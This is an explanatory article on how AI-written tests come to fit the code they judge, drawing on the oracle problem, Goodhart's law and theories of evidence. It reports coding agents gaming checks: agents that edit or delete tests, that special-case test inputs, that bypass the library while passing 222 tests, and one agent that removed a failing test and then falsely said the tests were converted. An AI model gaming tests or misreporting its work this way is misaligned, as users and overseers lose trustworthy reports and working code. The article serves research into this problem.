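# Tests Written After the Fact: How AI-Written Tests Come to Fit the Output They Are Meant to Judge

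## What a test is and where its expected answer comes from

A software test is a short program that runs another program and checks the result. Programmers write tests to find faults and to notice when a later change breaks something that used to work. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 papers, cites an estimate that developers spend more than 15% of their time writing unit tests, each of which checks one small piece of a program. Since 2020 researchers have tried to automate this work with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

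Often the same model now writes a program and then its tests, and can therefore take each test's expected answer from the program's own behaviour. A test written this way describes what the program does, so it can pass even when the program does not do what it should.

### The parts of a test

`StringUtils.equals` is a function in Apache Commons Lang, an open-source library for the programming language Java. It takes two pieces of text and returns true if they contain the same characters. Java has several types of text. A `String` cannot change once a program has created it, while a `StringBuilder` holds text that the program can go on editing. Both belong to a broader type, `CharSequence`, and the function accepts any two CharSequences. The text "abc" in a String and the text "abc" in a StringBuilder should therefore count as equal. A test of this looks as follows:

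```java
@Test
public void sameTextInTwoTypes() {
    CharSequence left  = "abc";
    CharSequence right = new StringBuilder("abc");
    boolean observed   = StringUtils.equals(left, right);
    assertEquals(true, observed);
}
```

The two pieces of text are the input. `StringUtils.equals` is the code under test, the function that the test checks. Running it on the input produces the observed value. The last line is the assertion, which compares the observed value with an expected value, here `true`, and fails if they differ. Programmers usually write the shorter forms `assertTrue(...)` and `assertFalse(...)`, whose names include the expected value.

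Some code needs a database, a network connection or another company's service to run. A test writer can replace any of these with a mock, a stand-in object that returns values the writer chose in advance. A test of an online shop might use a mock of the payment service that always returns "accepted". The test then checks how the shop handles a successful payment, without involving the real payment service.

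### The oracle problem

In the test above, running the code supplied only one side of the comparison, and the expected value, `true`, had to come from somewhere else. Software engineers call the source of the expected value an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications on this problem and related topics. According to the survey, researchers had made many advances in generating test inputs automatically over nearly four decades, but none of those advances settled what the program should do with the inputs.

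The survey also defines an oracle formally. Let *a* be one episode of testing, an input and the response to it. An oracle *D* maps *a* to true (acceptable) or false (unacceptable), and may leave some episodes without a verdict. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, so that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, so that it accepts everything correct. In general, no practical oracle is both. A test with the wrong expected value is neither, even on its single input. If the test above expected `false`, it would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one.

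The most direct source for an expected value is a specification, a statement of intended behaviour that does not depend on the code. For example, according to Adobe's *Class StringUtils*, which reproduces Apache's text as of 2014, `StringUtils.equals` returns true if its two inputs "represent equal sequences of characters". That sentence is enough to work out what should happen with "abc" and a StringBuilder holding "abc", without reading the code. But many programs have no specification, and Barr and colleagues observe that existing ones go out of date quickly.

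Testers who don't have an expected answer can use several substitutes. They can compare the program with a second version that someone else wrote independently. They can also check a relation between two runs, which doesn't require knowing what either result should be. For example, converting the StringBuilder to a String beforehand should never change the result of `equals`. They can treat any crash as a fault, since crashes nearly always are. If none of these works, a person judges the output.

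### Present behaviour as the oracle

The code itself is always available as another source of expected values. It suits regression tests, which are meant to fail if a later change alters present behaviour. *Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests* gives the basic method: run the current version on some input, query the result, write what comes back into an assertion, and run the test on later versions. The expected value is then a record of what the program did when the test was made. That is enough to detect change, but using it to judge correctness assumes, as Barr and colleagues spell out, that the earlier version can serve as an oracle.

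Two well-known generators from before the LLM era work this way. Randoop makes random sequences of calls to Java classes, runs them, and turns the results into assertions. In an example from its manual (Randoop, 2024), it creates an empty collection, checks whether it contains the number 100, gets `false`, and writes a test that expects `false`. All such tests pass when Randoop produces them, since it copied the expected values from the run. By default it treats even an exception, Java's signal that something has gone wrong, as correct behaviour, because it cannot determine which inputs a function forbids. Randoop also produces a separate file of error-revealing tests, which fail on the present code because the code breaks a general rule, such as the rule that every object must equal itself.

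Fraser and Arcuri (2011) presented the other generator, EvoSuite, as a way to produce whole sets of tests with high coverage. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, where a branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision point. EvoSuite evolves candidate tests through a process modelled on natural selection, favouring those that reach more of the code, then adds assertions that summarise the code's current behaviour.

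In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) tested whether generated tests help people find faults. In two experiments, 97 participants received Java classes with planted faults and documentation of the intended behaviour. Some wrote tests by hand and others used EvoSuite. Because EvoSuite generated its assertions from the faulty classes, they could expect wrong answers, which participants had to notice and correct. The tool raised coverage by up to 300%, but participants who used it did not find measurably more faults. Coverage measures which lines ran, regardless of whether the assertions expect the right values.

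### One fault, two opposite tests

`StringUtils.equals` itself was once faulty. It originally accepted only two Strings. The library's maintainers widened it to accept any two CharSequences but kept the old method of comparison, as Daniel Trebbien reported in Apache Commons' *StringUtils equals() relies on undefined behavior*. The faulty version went through three steps:

1. If both inputs are the same object in memory, return true.
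2. If either input is missing (`null` in Java), return false.
3. Otherwise, return whatever the first input's own `equals` method returns.

The fault is in the third step. A String's `equals` method returns true only if the other object is also a String, so comparing "abc" with a StringBuilder holding "abc" returned false. The correction kept the old comparison for pairs of Strings and compared all other pairs by their characters. In January 2012, mbenson changed the function and its test file together in *Revision 1234915*.

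Regression tests written before the function was widened could not have caught this fault, because nobody could pass a StringBuilder to the old function. There was no earlier answer to preserve, and tests on pairs of Strings would have kept passing. Barr and colleagues write the general case as *D*ᵢ₊₁ = *D*ᵢ ∪ Δ*D*. When version *i* + 1 of a program gains a feature, the old oracle *D*ᵢ needs an addition, Δ*D*, for the new behaviour. A generator that derives Δ*D* from the new code includes the fault in it. High coverage would not have helped either, because three tests can execute every line of the faulty function without using a StringBuilder: one with the same object twice, one with a missing input, and one with "abc" and "abd".

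The fault is now number 14 from the Lang library in Defects4J, a collection of 854 real faults from 17 open-source Java projects, each stored with the faulty code and the developers' corrected code. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) asked an LLM twice for unit tests of the function containing this fault. They used the same prompt template both times and changed only the version of the function, from correct to faulty. Given the correct version, the model wrote a test asserting that "abc" and a StringBuilder holding "abc" are equal. It wrote a test with the same name and input for the faulty version, but asserted that they are unequal. Each test passes on the version the model was given.

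Zhao and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often models do this. An LLM also differs from EvoSuite in that it can draw on a function's name, similar code from its training and any documentation in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models shown faulty code still wrote some tests that exposed the fault, though fewer than when they saw correct code. The expected value in an LLM's test may therefore come from the intended behaviour or from the code, and the finished assertion looks the same in both cases.

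### Four classes of test

Running a test on both the faulty code and the reference version, which the experimenters take as correct, shows which kind of test it is. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) names the four possible outcomes. The examples in the table are tests of `StringUtils.equals`.

| | Passes on the reference version | Fails on the reference version |
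|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | **Weak test**: expects "abc" and "abc", both Strings, to be equal | **Fault-enforcing test**: expects "abc" and a StringBuilder holding "abc" to be unequal |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | **Fault-revealing test**: expects "abc" and a StringBuilder holding "abc" to be equal | **Invalid test**: expects "abc" and "ABC" to be equal, although the function distinguishes capitals |

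A weak test may be accurate but not exercise the faulty code. A fault-enforcing test does more harm, because it passes while the fault is present and fails once somebody repairs it. That person then has to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong. Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones in all three projects that Charoosaei and colleagues studied.

The classes depend on the choice of reference version, which can itself have faults. Apache's corrected `equals` called a helper function to compare characters. A later report, Apache Commons' *StringUtils#equals fails with Index OOBE on non-Strings with identical leading prefix*, describes the same call crashing in version 3.4 of the library when given "foo" and "foobar" as non-String inputs. A test that expected the crash would have passed on that version, even though the crash was a bug.

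Outside an experiment, developers rarely have a reference version, so they see only whether a test passes on the code they have. A passing test is a sound guard against later changes if that code is correct, but it is either weak or fault-enforcing if the code is faulty, and developers can't tell from the pass alone which case they are in.

### How coding agents write and run tests

A coding agent is an LLM that can edit files and run commands. When asked to build a feature, it typically writes the code, writes tests, runs both, and reports to the user that the tests pass. A test failure can mean that the code is wrong or that the test is wrong, and a human developer investigates which. According to Charoosaei and colleagues, LLM-based test generators instead treat the code as correct and repair or discard the test. In their own experiment, which copied the design of recent generators, the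 model wrote a test for the changed lines, saw the result of running it, and had up to six turns to produce a passing test.

A fault-revealing test fails on faulty code by definition, so a procedure that keeps only passing tests discards every fault-revealing test it produces. Charoosaei and colleagues could count such tests only because they kept some failing tests that existing generators would have discarded. Unlike these generators, a coding agent can also change the code when a test fails, but it decides for itself whether to change the code or the test.

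Barr and colleagues trace the assertion back to Alan Turing, who wanted the developer to write the assertions and a different person to check them. An agent working alone does both jobs. If an agent had written the faulty `StringUtils.equals` and then the test that expects "abc" and a StringBuilder with the same text to be unequal, its report that the tests pass would have been accurate.

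## How fitting tests to outputs relates to Goodhart's law

A user who asks a coding agent for passing tests has turned a measure of the code into a target. What can then go wrong is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank may notice that inflation follows growth in some measure of the money supply. If the bank starts to steer that measure, lenders and borrowers change how they move money, and the relationship may break down. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

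### Four variants of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In the examples here, the measure is test results and the goal is good software.

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also chooses luck. Suppose an agent writes many versions of a program and keeps the one with the best test score. Let each score be *M* = *G* + *ε*, where *G* is the version's real quality and *ε* is luck, such as whether its faults lie where no test looks. If *G* and *ε* are independent and normally distributed around zero, a version with score *m* has an expected quality of *m* · Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ε*)). When quality and luck vary equally, half of the winner's lead is luck on average.
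- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Among ordinary databases, a faster result on a speed test usually means a better database. The fastest result of all may come from a program that skips the work.
- Causal: the measure and the goal have gone together, but raising the measure does not bring about the goal. Careful testers tend to reach high coverage and also to find many faults. When Fraser and colleagues gave people a tool that raised coverage directly, they did not find measurably more faults.
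- Adversarial: somebody with a different goal exploits the measure. A contractor whose payment depends on passing tests can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

In each example, the measure's definition stays the same while the things it measures change. A test that an agent writes or edits after seeing the output doesn't obviously meet that condition.

### Which side changes

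*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary software development as a loop in which a developer or agent revises an implementation *P* until *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass. *E* is an evaluator such as a test suite, *R* is the written requirements, and *M* is the assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run. Only *P* changes within one run of the loop, so the loop fits the code to the test.

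An agent that writes tests after finishing a program does the reverse, holding *P* fixed and changing *E* until the two agree. An agent that can edit both files may change either one after a failure, and it stops when *P* and *E* agree.

The faulty `StringUtils.equals`, which returned false for "abc" and a StringBuilder holding "abc", could have led to any of these. If a fixed test expected true, an agent could have passed it by repairing the comparison or by adding a line that returns true whenever the text is "abc". If no test existed, the agent could have run the function, seen `false`, and written a test that expects `false`. If it could edit both the code and the test, it could have written a test expecting true, tried a repair, broken something else, undone the repair, and changed the expected value to false. The finished files would then look the same as if the agent had copied the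 function's output into the test from the start.

### Whether fitting a test to code falls under the law

Goodhart's law applies to a relationship that people have already observed between a measure and what it is meant to measure. A test written after the code has never been used to tell good programs from bad ones, so it has no earlier reliability to lose. But people have long relied on the report that "all tests pass", because many test suites contain expected answers that somebody worked out from the intended behaviour.

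Goodhart's law also applies only when there is pressure on the measure. A coding agent told to finish with a passing test suite is under such pressure, but Randoop is not, because its regression tests pass automatically.

For Goodhart's law to apply, the measured behaviour must also change while the measure stays the same. Fitting tests to outputs meets this condition least well, because an agent that rewrites a test to match a program changes the measure and leaves the program as it was. If a boxer sweats off water to get under a weight limit, the reading becomes a poor guide to the boxer's normal weight, as Goodhart's law describes. If the boxer adjusts the scale instead, that is tampering, and the law isn't needed to explain why the reading is wrong.

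The case for still calling this Goodhart's law depends on treating the whole test suite as the measure. The meaning of "all tests pass" then stays the same, and the behaviour under pressure is everything the agent does, including its edits to test files. Tests used to pass mainly because the code was correct, and the agent now makes them pass another way, which is the causal variant of the law. Editing the test is also often the easiest way. In the `equals` example, the edit changes one word, from `true` to `false`, while the real repair needed a new way to compare characters.

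One objection to applying Goodhart's law here is that the law would then cover any false report. A laboratory that forges a certificate also produces the desired result by another route, and people call that forgery. A more practical objection is that the two problems need different remedies. Adding tests or hiding some of them helps when code has been fitted to a test. But more tests of the same kind add nothing when an agent fits the tests to the code, since it can fit a hundred as easily as one. Taking the expected value from a source other than the code does help.

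Goodhart's law therefore describes an agent that changes a failing test in order to finish, if the measure is the whole test suite. A test whose expected value came from the code in the first place doesn't fit the law and is closer to a circular argument. Passing it is weak evidence because the test was almost certain to pass, whether or not there was pressure to make it pass.

### Code fitted to a fixed test

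Goodhart's law applies directly when the tests are fixed and an agent can run them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied such a case at Microsoft, using GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each agent had to take an interactive data table written in React, a web framework, and rebuild it in Angular, another framework, as a library of parts that other programmers could use in their own applications. The original table served as the specification, and 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with it. The tests needed a working page to click on, so they ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library.

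The researchers compared three conditions, running each model three times in each. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards. In the second, the agent could run the tests, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the agent could also run the tests, but its instructions left out that warning and some other guidance. Agents with access saw only each test's name and whether it passed, not its source code.

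Ma and colleagues then audited four of the table's functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid. For each, they checked whether the demo used the library or contained its own copy of the behaviour.

| Condition | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
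| No access to tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access, with warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access, with warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Access, no warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Access, no warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The GPT run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. In the other 11 runs with access, the agents passed at least 221 tests, and in seven of those runs the demo bypassed the library for at least one function. Of the 20 bypassed functions, 12 existed in the library but the demo never called them, and eight had no working version there.

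To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced library functions with versions that do nothing. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. The same change made 12 of the 29 fail in a Claude run that did use its library.

The score therefore ranked some results in the wrong order. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library and passed 221 tests, while the agents without access produced real but incomplete libraries and passed between 148 and 189. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access, but none in its six runs with access.

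Goodhart's law describes this result because the 222 tests stayed the same while access to them changed what the agents built. Ma and colleagues do not call it cheating or reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a flaw in a measure of success. A correct library would have passed every test, and nobody tampered with them. The study has only 18 runs on one task, so it shows that access to the tests can have this effect but not how common the effect is. The researchers also had to write connecting code to test the libraries from the no-access runs, which may have affected those scores somewhat.

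Krentsel and colleagues at Berkeley, including the computer scientist Ion Stoica, give a starker example. An agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves and retrieves values by name. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could work out each one on request. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the case from a talk by Stoica and says the agent had noticed the pattern in the test data.

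This was possible because the requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and because the test data did not resemble real data. Krentsel and colleagues point out that fixing one of these omissions would not have fixed the other. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this shortcut but left the requirement unwritten. They admit that they hadn't thought to write it down.

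### How often agents edit or delete tests

Researchers can provoke deliberate test editing by giving an agent a task it cannot finish honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the specification. The "one-off" versions change one expected value, while the "conflicting" versions add a test that requires a different answer to the same question. Agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the agent had taken a shortcut.

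On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real repair jobs in open-source projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones, counting every kind of shortcut. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their shortcuts on the conflicting tasks. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised particular test inputs, redefined what "equal" meant, or counted calls so that it could give different answers to the same input. Making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing them, but did not block these other methods. When agents could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

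Those models are now old. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, gives a shortcut rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In November, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reported rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. No run ended with an edited test, and every shortcut was in the code. These figures can't be compared with the 76%, because Ghosh used short, self-contained problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, and GPT-5 had already scored only 2.9% on the one-off versions of those in 2025. In December, however, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks.

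Rates are also mostly low on tasks that agents can finish honestly. *TensorBench* (2026) used two LLM judges to check the work of seven agents for weakened tests, new tests that prove nothing, and empty changes. Five agents had rates of 1.5% or less. Qwen3 reached 17.0% and Gemini 3.1 5.4%, mainly by writing new tests that pass whatever the code does. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) lists no cases of any of eight models skipping existing tests. But agents have deleted tests in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that removed a failing test it could not convert, then told the user that the tests were converted.

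*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with human programmers. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes that a project's maintainers review) from 391 Java projects. It compares pull requests with and without signs of an agent's involvement within each project, adjusting for the size of the change. The odds that an agent-supported pull request added tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times those for a human-authored one. The odds were 0.70 to 0.76 times those for a human-authored one for modifying tests, and 0.51 to 0.77 times for deleting them.

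This is good evidence that agents do not routinely remove existing tests in real projects, but weaker evidence that they handle tests well. The study excludes rejected pull requests, and maintainers may have rejected the worst ones. An agent may also leave a test alone when it ought to update it. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but did not check the new behaviour. And if an agent writes a test, sees it fail and changes the expected value before submitting its work, the pull request shows only an added test.

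A count of modified tests also doesn't show why an agent changed them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 fixes for slow code in which agents had changed test files. The agents modified existing test cases in 25% of the fixes, both modified and added cases in another 19%, and removed tests in only three fixes. But most of the test files that the agent Codex modified were regenerated "golden files" from a single project. A golden file stores a program's expected output, and regenerating it usually means running the new code and saving the result as the expected answer. This is correct if the output was supposed to change, but otherwise it fits the test to faulty output.

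In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) looked for tampering more directly, screening 504 steps in which four coding agents worked on small programs, with and without a page of project rules. No agent added a marker telling the test runner to skip a test. In 45 steps, agents removed assertion lines from existing test files, 101 lines in total. But no agent's version passed its own tests while failing the tests that came with the program in any of the 504 steps, so whatever the reasons for the removals, they weren't hiding a failure of the original tests.

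### Why fitting needs no intent to cheat

Even when agents rarely tamper with tests, most of the problem remains, because a test can fit the code without anyone changing the test. Often it is enough to write the tests last, since the agent can then copy the expected answers from the program. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reconstructed when agents had written the tests in 5,439 patches. In 52.0% of the patches, every surviving test came after the last necessary change to the code. In another 31.3%, the tests arrived in the same step as that change, with none before it. Only 16.7% had any surviving test from an earlier point. Discarding failing tests, as LLM-based generators do, can also leave only tests that fit the code, even if the agent believes each failure is a mistake in the test.

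A shared misunderstanding can make tests fit a program's output even when the agent never looks at that output. One line in Dhuri's rules file required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might repeat, such as a payment. The key is a label that lets a program recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The agent Codex CLI applied the rule to operations where the task had not asked for a key. The file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, so Dhuri accepts that the text supports this interpretation.

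Codex CLI then wrote tests based on the same interpretation, and they passed in all 36 of its steps under the rules file. Before any agent ran, Dhuri had written hidden tests from the task description, and those tests never sent a key. Codex CLI scored 67.7% on them with the rules file and 99.0% without it. In 11 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, while the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex CLI's messages openly stated that the program now required a key.

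## Why a criterion chosen after the result is weak evidence

A pass on Codex CLI's own tests was much weaker evidence than a pass on Dhuri's hidden tests, and probability theory can quantify such differences.

The argument applies to any acceptance criterion, which is a condition an output must meet to count as a success, such as the expected value in a test or a target for a program's speed. A criterion is post-hoc if somebody chose or changed it after seeing the output.

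### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer gives a piece of code a 0.6 chance of being correct and then learns that it passed a test. Correct code passes this test 95% of the time, since the test itself may contain a mistake. Faulty code passes with probability *f*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(correct | pass) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × *f*)

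The numerator is the chance that the code is correct and passes, and the denominator is the chance that it passes at all. If *f* is 0.2, the probability that code that passes is correct is 0.57 / 0.65, or about 0.88. If *f* is 0.8, a pass raises the probability only to 0.64. If the author fitted the test so that any code would pass, correct or faulty, the probability stays at 0.6.

| Chance that faulty code passes | Chance that correct code passes | Probability of correct code after a pass | Probability of correct code after a failure |
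|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 1 (fitted test) | 1 | 0.60 | No failure is possible |

A pass is evidence that the code is correct only to the extent that correct code is more likely to pass than faulty code. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by this ratio. The odds start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. With *f* at 0.2, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so a pass raises the odds to about 7.1, which is again a probability of 0.88. Passing a second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the probability to 0.97. A fitted test has a ratio of 1, so passing it leaves the odds unchanged.

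Almost all of a test's value comes from failing faulty code. Even if correct code always passed, with *f* at 0.2 a pass would put the probability that the code is correct at only 0.88.

A test fitted to the code's output should neither raise nor lower a developer's confidence in the code. If 95% of an agent's earlier programs of the same kind were correct, the developer can reasonably be 95% confident in the next one based on that record, with or without the fitted test.

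### Rules that keep only passing tests

For a generator that discards failing tests, call the present code *c* and the set of candidate tests *S*. The rule keeps

*S*(*c*) = { *t* in *S* : *t* passes on *c* }

Every test in *S*(*c*) passes on *c* by definition, whether *c* is correct or faulty. If the tests give the same result each time they run, they have no chance of revealing a fault in *c*. In statistics, the power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, so this procedure has zero power against faults already in *c*.

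Better candidate tests don't help if the rule discards them when they fail. A candidate might check that `StringUtils.equals` returns true for "abc" and a StringBuilder holding "abc", as Apache's description requires, but it fails on the faulty version and is discarded. A developer who saw that failure would have lowered the probability that the code is correct from 0.6 to 0.09, using the first row of the table, while one who sees only the kept tests stays at 0.6.

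An agent that only sometimes changes the expected value to match the output falls between these cases. Suppose its first draft is as good as the test in the first row, but when the code fails that draft, the agent makes this change half the time. Faulty code now passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and correct code with probability 0.975. A pass raises the developer's probability that the code is correct to 0.71 instead of 0.88.

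### Choosing among many criteria

An agent can also get a pass by choosing which criterion to report, without altering any of them. Suppose a user asks for a faster web page, and the agent can choose from 20 measures, such as the typical loading time, the slowest loading time, and the amount of data sent. Suppose also that a worthless change has a 0.2 chance of appearing to improve each measure, independently of the others. The chance that it appears to improve at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99. With five measures the chance is 0.67, and with ten it is 0.89.

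Real measures tend to be correlated, which usually lowers these figures. Reporting every result also removes most of the problem. A worthless change would meet about four of the 20 criteria on average, while a change with a 0.95 chance of meeting each would meet about 19. A reader could easily tell the two apart from the full results, but not from a report of a single success.

The same calculation applies to statistical testing, where researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive on each test. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, according to an example Mohseni quotes in *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*.

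The same problem can arise without the agent taking all 20 measurements. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that even a single analysis can have it if the details of the analysis depended on the data. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, describes a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men but not women, tests only the men, and then denies having searched for a result because there was only one comparison. The researcher would have tested the women if the pattern had appeared there. Similarly, an agent might notice that repeat visits have become faster and write one test, for repeat visits. If it would have tested first visits instead if those had become faster, its one test was almost as easy to pass as the best of several.

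### Severe tests

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether known facts support a theory built to fit them. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have found the claim false if it were false. For code, the probability that a test would catch wrong code is roughly 1 − *f*, which is 0.8 and 0.2 for the two ordinary tests in the table and zero for the fitted one.

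Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and it needs no starting probability such as 0.6. Mayo would therefore not describe the evidence as raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.88, but both approaches depend on how easily faulty code could have passed. Mayo counts choosing the test criterion in a way that undermines severity as a "biasing selection effect".

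If somebody built a claim from the data, we also have to judge the rule they followed. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, asks how likely the rule was to produce such a good fit if the claim were false. Immanuel Velikovsky, for example, argued that a chunk of Jupiter once passed close to the Earth and caused catastrophes. Some ancient cultures kept good records but mentioned no such events, and he attributed their silence to collective amnesia. Under this rule, any culture's silence would be attributed to amnesia, even if the culture had forgotten nothing, so the rule's success in explaining the silence is no evidence of amnesia. An agent that blames every failing test on a wrong expected value is following a similar rule.

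Mayo also gives a statistical case that resembles an agent's loop of editing and rerunning. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated to contain the true value 95% of the time. If the true size of an effect is zero and the sample size is fixed, the interval wrongly excludes zero 5% of the time. If the researcher instead keeps collecting data until the interval excludes zero, the chance of a wrong exclusion becomes high, or even 1, although the final calculation looks the same.

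It can still be legitimate to use the same data to arrive at a claim and to support it. Mayo once searched for the car that had dented a 1976 Camaro and found one nearby whose tail fin matched the dent. The police made the driver back into the Camaro. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had picked out this car because it matched the dent, but a car that hadn't hit the Camaro would have been very unlikely to match so well.

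According to Mayo, critics confuse two senses in which a procedure can guarantee a fit. It may produce a claim that fits whatever the data are, or one that fits whether or not the claim is true. Averaging a class's exam scores guarantees a fit only in the first sense. The calculation always yields an average that fits the scores, but a false average would not fit them.

Whether a fitted test is severe therefore depends on the claim being tested. If an agent copies `false` from the faulty `equals` into a test, the run is strong evidence that the function returns `false` for that input, because the agent would have recorded a different value if the function had returned one. But it is not evidence that the function is correct, because the agent would have copied a wrong answer just as readily as a right one. Developers go wrong when they treat evidence of what the function returns as evidence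 that it is correct.

### Use-novelty

John Worrall, a philosopher of science who debated Mayo on this for decades, starts from a stricter idea called use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, and in the simplest version only such evidence counts. But in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) accepts that scientists are right to use data to fill in the details of their theories. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits.

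Worrall's solution is to distinguish two kinds of support. For anyone who already accepts that light is a wave, the pattern strongly supports a particular wavelength. It doesn't support the wave theory itself, because the theory could have accommodated a different wavelength. Worrall contrasts this with creationists who explain fossils by saying that God put pictures of extinct animals in the rocks. The fossils support that version of creationism only for people who already believe in creationism. Unlike creationism, the wave theory has strong evidence from elsewhere.

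A test fitted to code has the same structure. If a developer already accepts that the code is correct, its output is a very good guide to the right expected value. But passing the resulting test cannot support that assumption, because the developer needed the assumption to get the expected value. Mayo and Worrall disagree about how to treat data used twice, but their accounts lead to the same verdict in this case.

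### The objection that timing is irrelevant

Neither account requires a criterion to come before the result. Worrall calls the order of theory and evidence "a complete historical irrelevance". Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists still count the oddity as strong support for the theory.

Some critics deny that prediction has any special value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this view to John Stuart Mill, who thought successful predictions were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds in its favour, and that those grounds, not the timing, make it stronger. Colin Howson later argued that a theory's content is fixed, and a given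 fact either contradicts it or doesn't. Many Bayesian statisticians agree because they accept the likelihood principle, by which the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis.

This objection is partly right. A test with the right expected value is accurate no matter who wrote it or when. A developer who can compare that value with a specification, such as Apache's description of `equals`, doesn't need to know the test's history. The likelihood principle is also compatible with the calculations above, because a developer who knows only that "all tests pass" has that report as data, and its probability depends on how the agent chose the tests.

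But checking every expected value isn't always enough. Suppose an agent runs the faulty `equals` on ten pairs of inputs, notices that it gets the seven pairs of Strings right and the three mixed pairs wrong, and writes tests only for the seven. Every expected value is correct, and the tests show that the function works on those seven pairs. But they are very weak evidence about other inputs, because the agent left out the pairs that failed.

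A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same point. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people trust only the second person about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has a method that works, while anyone can recite results they have already seen.

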